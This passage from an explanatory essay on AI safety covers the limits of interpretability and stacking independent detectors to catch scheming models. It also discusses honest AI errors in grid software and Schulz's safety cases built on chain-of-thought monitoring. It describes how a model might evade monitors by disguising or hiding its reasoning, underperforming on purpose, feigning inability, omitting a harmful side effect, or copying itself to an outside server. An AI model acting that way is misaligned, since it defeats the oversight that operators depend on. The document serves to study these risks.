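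*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that people could not understand some AI decisions even in principle. It compares decisions to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. This comparison seems weak, because any decision an AI makes results from a finite calculation, which would explain it to anyone with time to follow every step. The paper's argument about memory is better. People can hold about seven items in mind at once, and a machine that could hold a trillion might rely on reasons too big for anyone to take in.

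The hopeful view is also unproven. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls it the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. The strong form is that people could understand everything important about how a certain class of intelligent systems behaves, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. The weak form is that they could understand most of it. The paper offers no argument for either form and leaves the class of systems to be defined later. Even if the principle is true, the operator has limited time, and might understand most of the AI's behaviour but not the part that keeps a port open.

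The AI could try to teach people what slack is. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that a model could give examples of its concepts and quiz people to find gaps in their understanding. People would show that they had learned a concept by predicting how it applies to new cases. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends a similar standard from the computer scientist Donald Michie. A *weak* machine learner gets better at prediction, and a *strong* one also states explicitly what it has learned. An *ultra-strong* one teaches people well enough to measurably improve their performance. Muggleton and colleagues were the first to demonstrate ultra-strong learning in an experiment.

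Such a test would expose a nonsensical explanation. If engineers can use slack to predict how the network will behave in storms they haven't studied, they have learned something real. But a lesson can be accurate and still leave out something important. If moving the slack north also keeps a port open, the AI could omit this, and the engineers would still pass the test.

If engineers use a second AI as a translator, they also have to decide whether to trust the translator, which might tell them what they expect to hear, like the human simulator in ARC's vault example. This may be easier than deciding whether to trust the planner. A less capable translator is less able to scheme, and engineers can test it on passages they already understand. But a less capable translator is also more likely to misunderstand a planner that thinks in ways it can't.

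### How reliable would inspection have to be?

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used to believe that looking inside models was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In 2025, writing in a personal capacity, he explained why he had changed his mind. Inspection is attractive because a deceptive AI can easily say the right things, while faking its thoughts seems much harder. Nanda thinks people who argue this way are stricter about the flaws of behavioural tests than about the equally basic flaws of inspection.

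Tools for reading activations make errors and miss things, and researchers have no answer key for checking how much they have missed. Models also seem to contain messy special cases and half-learned habits alongside their cleaner mechanisms. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the cleaner mechanisms, but he can't be sure. Finding evidence of deception is also much easier than proving that there is none. He asks whether people would need to understand 90% of a model, or 99%, or 99.99%.

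One reader suggested that anyone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Another agreed in principle, but said that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model they address. Nanda worried that a superintelligence could hide something in a system that people thought they understood. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), the problem of credibly showing that a model has no dangerous mechanisms is "largely unsolved", even when the model's weights are public.

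Nanda concludes that no current line of research, on inspection or on behaviour, will make safeguards against superintelligence highly reliable. He suggests roughly defining "highly reliable" as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He makes an exception for breakthroughs, especially by large numbers of AIs doing research, whose effects he doesn't feel able to predict. AI has since proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, so this is a serious exception.

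Nanda still considers inspection worth funding as one of several safety methods. Probes that need little compute could serve as a first layer, and researchers could make behavioural tests more informative by steering a model into believing that nobody is testing it. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) is more hopeful, and argues that solving deception would reduce a broad class of risks and make evaluations trustworthy. Nanda's approach doesn't depend on solving deception, since even an unreliable tool is useful if it makes different mistakes from the other tools.

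In the earlier example of the developer who discards flagged models, one detector let through 20 of 200 schemers, so a model that passed had about a 2.5% chance of being a schemer. Suppose the developer adds a second detector that also catches 90% of schemers and wrongly flags 1% of honest models. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it catches 18 of the remaining 20 schemers, and the chance falls to about 0.25%. If it misses the same schemers as the first, all 20 still pass and the chance stays at about 2.5%.

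If three detectors were independent, they would together catch 99.9% of schemers. But suppose that 2 of the original 200 schemers work as Soares describes and never represent what they are doing as deception. A chain-of-thought monitor, a probe and a tool that describes activations might all miss these two. If they did, adding more detectors of this kind would never bring the chance that an AI that passes is a schemer below about 0.25%.

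Whether 0.25% is low enough depends on what the operator stands to gain and lose. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is a schemer, *B* the benefit of the plan if it isn't, and *C* the cost of the disaster if it is. Carrying out the plan is worthwhile on average if (1 − p) × B is greater than p × C, or

p < B/(B + C)

If the new software would save $2 billion and sabotage would cost $200 billion, the highest acceptable chance of sabotage is about 1%. Meeting that limit takes two independent detectors. If sabotage would cost $2 trillion, the limit falls to about 0.1%, and two detectors are no longer enough. For a plan that could kill everyone, the limit is far lower, unless refusing the plan is also extremely dangerous. That exception is presumably why Soares would accept odds only slightly better than even for an action on which humanity's future depends. A grid operator can keep its old software,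 so it should demand much better odds.

The formula treats the decision as a single gamble. If forty countries each took an independent 0.25% risk with their national grids, there would be a chance of almost 10% that at least one would suffer sabotage.

The operator also has to know that the detectors fail independently. Researchers would have to test this by running the second detector on schemers that the first one missed. It would have to catch about 30 of them in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than one in ten. Since the first detector misses only one schemer in ten, researchers would need about 300 known schemers to find those 30. Smith and colleagues describe a shortage of known deceptions, so for now an operator would largely be guessing about whether the detectors fail independently.

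### What if an honest AI is wrong?

Suppose the inspection is perfect and the AI is completely honest. The AI read in the manufacturer's manual that a protective switch resets in a fifth of a second, and it built its method for isolating faults around that figure. Ten years ago, a maintenance crew replaced the switches in one region with a model that takes two seconds, and nobody updated the records. During the first big storm, the software reconnects lines too early and the fault spreads. Inspectors would have found only careful, well-meant engineering in the AI's reasoning.

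This limits how much improving inspection can help. Suppose software of this size and novelty has a 5% chance of containing a disastrous honest mistake. With a 2.5% chance of scheming, the total risk is about 7.4%. A second independent detector lowers it to about 5.2%, but even a hundred more could not bring it below 5%. At that point, the operator would gain more from testing the switches.

Inspection can still help find honest mistakes. An honest AI will usually say which assumptions it hasn't checked, and its reasoning may show where it relied on an old manual. Engineers could then test those assumptions first. But somebody has to go to the substation and time a switch, which checks the AI's work rather than its motives.

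People often trust experts whose plans they can't follow. A patient lets a surgeon operate without understanding the procedure, and doesn't usually worry much about the surgeon's intentions. The patient relies on the surgeon's training, results with earlier patients and a hospital that investigates deaths, which are all mainly evidence of competence. The grid AI may have done well in engineering tests, but it has never rebuilt a national grid.

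An honest and competent AI can also have a different idea of harm from ours. If it measures the harm of a power cut by the amount of electricity that customers don't receive, it will see little wrong with cutting off a small dialysis clinic for six hours to spare a factory a one-hour cut. It wouldn't hide this choice, because it wouldn't think the choice needed explaining. An inspector who noticed the choice would probably object, but would first have to find it among thousands of similar choices about who loses power and when.

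### Can developers turn monitoring into a safety case?

In industries such as nuclear power, companies often have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, considers how developers could build one for AI from the monitoring of written reasoning. He takes up four kinds of argument that other researchers had described, from the easiest to make to the hardest:

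- *Inability*: the system can't cause a catastrophe.
- *Control*: it might be able to, but safeguards would stop it.
- *Trustworthiness*: it could, but there is good evidence that it won't choose to.
- *Deference*: another AI, which people have reason to trust, says that it won't.

Developers have mostly argued that their models are safe because they aren't capable of causing a catastrophe, which becomes harder to argue as models improve. Schulz proposes replacing this with a two-part argument. The developer first shows that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning, then shows that a monitor would catch any written reasoning that made a catastrophe possible.

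This argument is better than the operator's in one important way. It claims that harmful *work* would show, because the model can't do the work without writing it out, and that is easier to test than the operator's assumption that harmful intent would show. The chain of thought may even include irrelevant or invented reasoning, as long as the model can't use it to work out something dangerous unnoticed.

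To test the first part, developers would run their usual tests of dangerous abilities while preventing the model from reasoning in text. If the model works through the problem in its answer instead, they could overestimate what it can do without written reasoning. They could also underestimate this if the model deliberately does badly, or if they don't let it write meaningless filler, which can let a model do more computation.

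For the second part, developers would try to help the model evade the monitor. They would tell the model how the monitor works, suggest ways to disguise its reasoning, give it private space to plan, and have another program search for better tricks. Schulz argues that a control case fails if any prompt lets the model get past the monitor, because a widely used model will eventually read about such tricks, perhaps in research papers. A trustworthiness case is less demanding because the monitor only has to work during pre-release testing, when developers can control what the model reads.

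Training is a harder problem. Enough training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it, so developers need to show that ordinary training didn't apply comparable pressure. Nobody has a rigorous way to compare the two. A model might also pretend that it can't disguise its reasoning. Schulz calls this a potentially critical weakness and proposes a different kind of test that might get around it.

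The first part of the argument has become harder to make since he published it in October 2025, because models such as GPT-6 Astra can do much more without writing out their reasoning. It may fail for the grid anyway, because an AI that controls the substations can cause a blackout with one command. The operator would have to make the AI less able to cause harm, for instance by letting it write code but not run it, and by having a separate system approve each switching command. Even then, the code would need a separate safety case if the AI could put something dangerous in it without much written reasoning.

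Schulz illustrates the argument with one danger, an AI copying itself to an outside server, and says a complete safety case would also have to cover every other way an AI could cause a catastrophe. For the grid, those include honest mistakes, which a monitor for dangerous reasoning isn't designed to flag.

The approach also stops working as models surpass people. Schulz expects that very capable models might use what he calls *alien reasoning*, which would read like a proof in an abstract branch of mathematics to someone who has never studied it. Training models to stay understandable might prevent this, but it could also limit what they can do, and the operator wants the AI because it can do what engineers can't. If only a superhuman monitor could follow the planner's reasoning, the safety case might come to depend on deference to that monitor, and the operator would need evidence that it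 was competent and trustworthy. Inspecting the monitor's reasoning could supply some of that evidence, but only if people could understand it better than the planner's.
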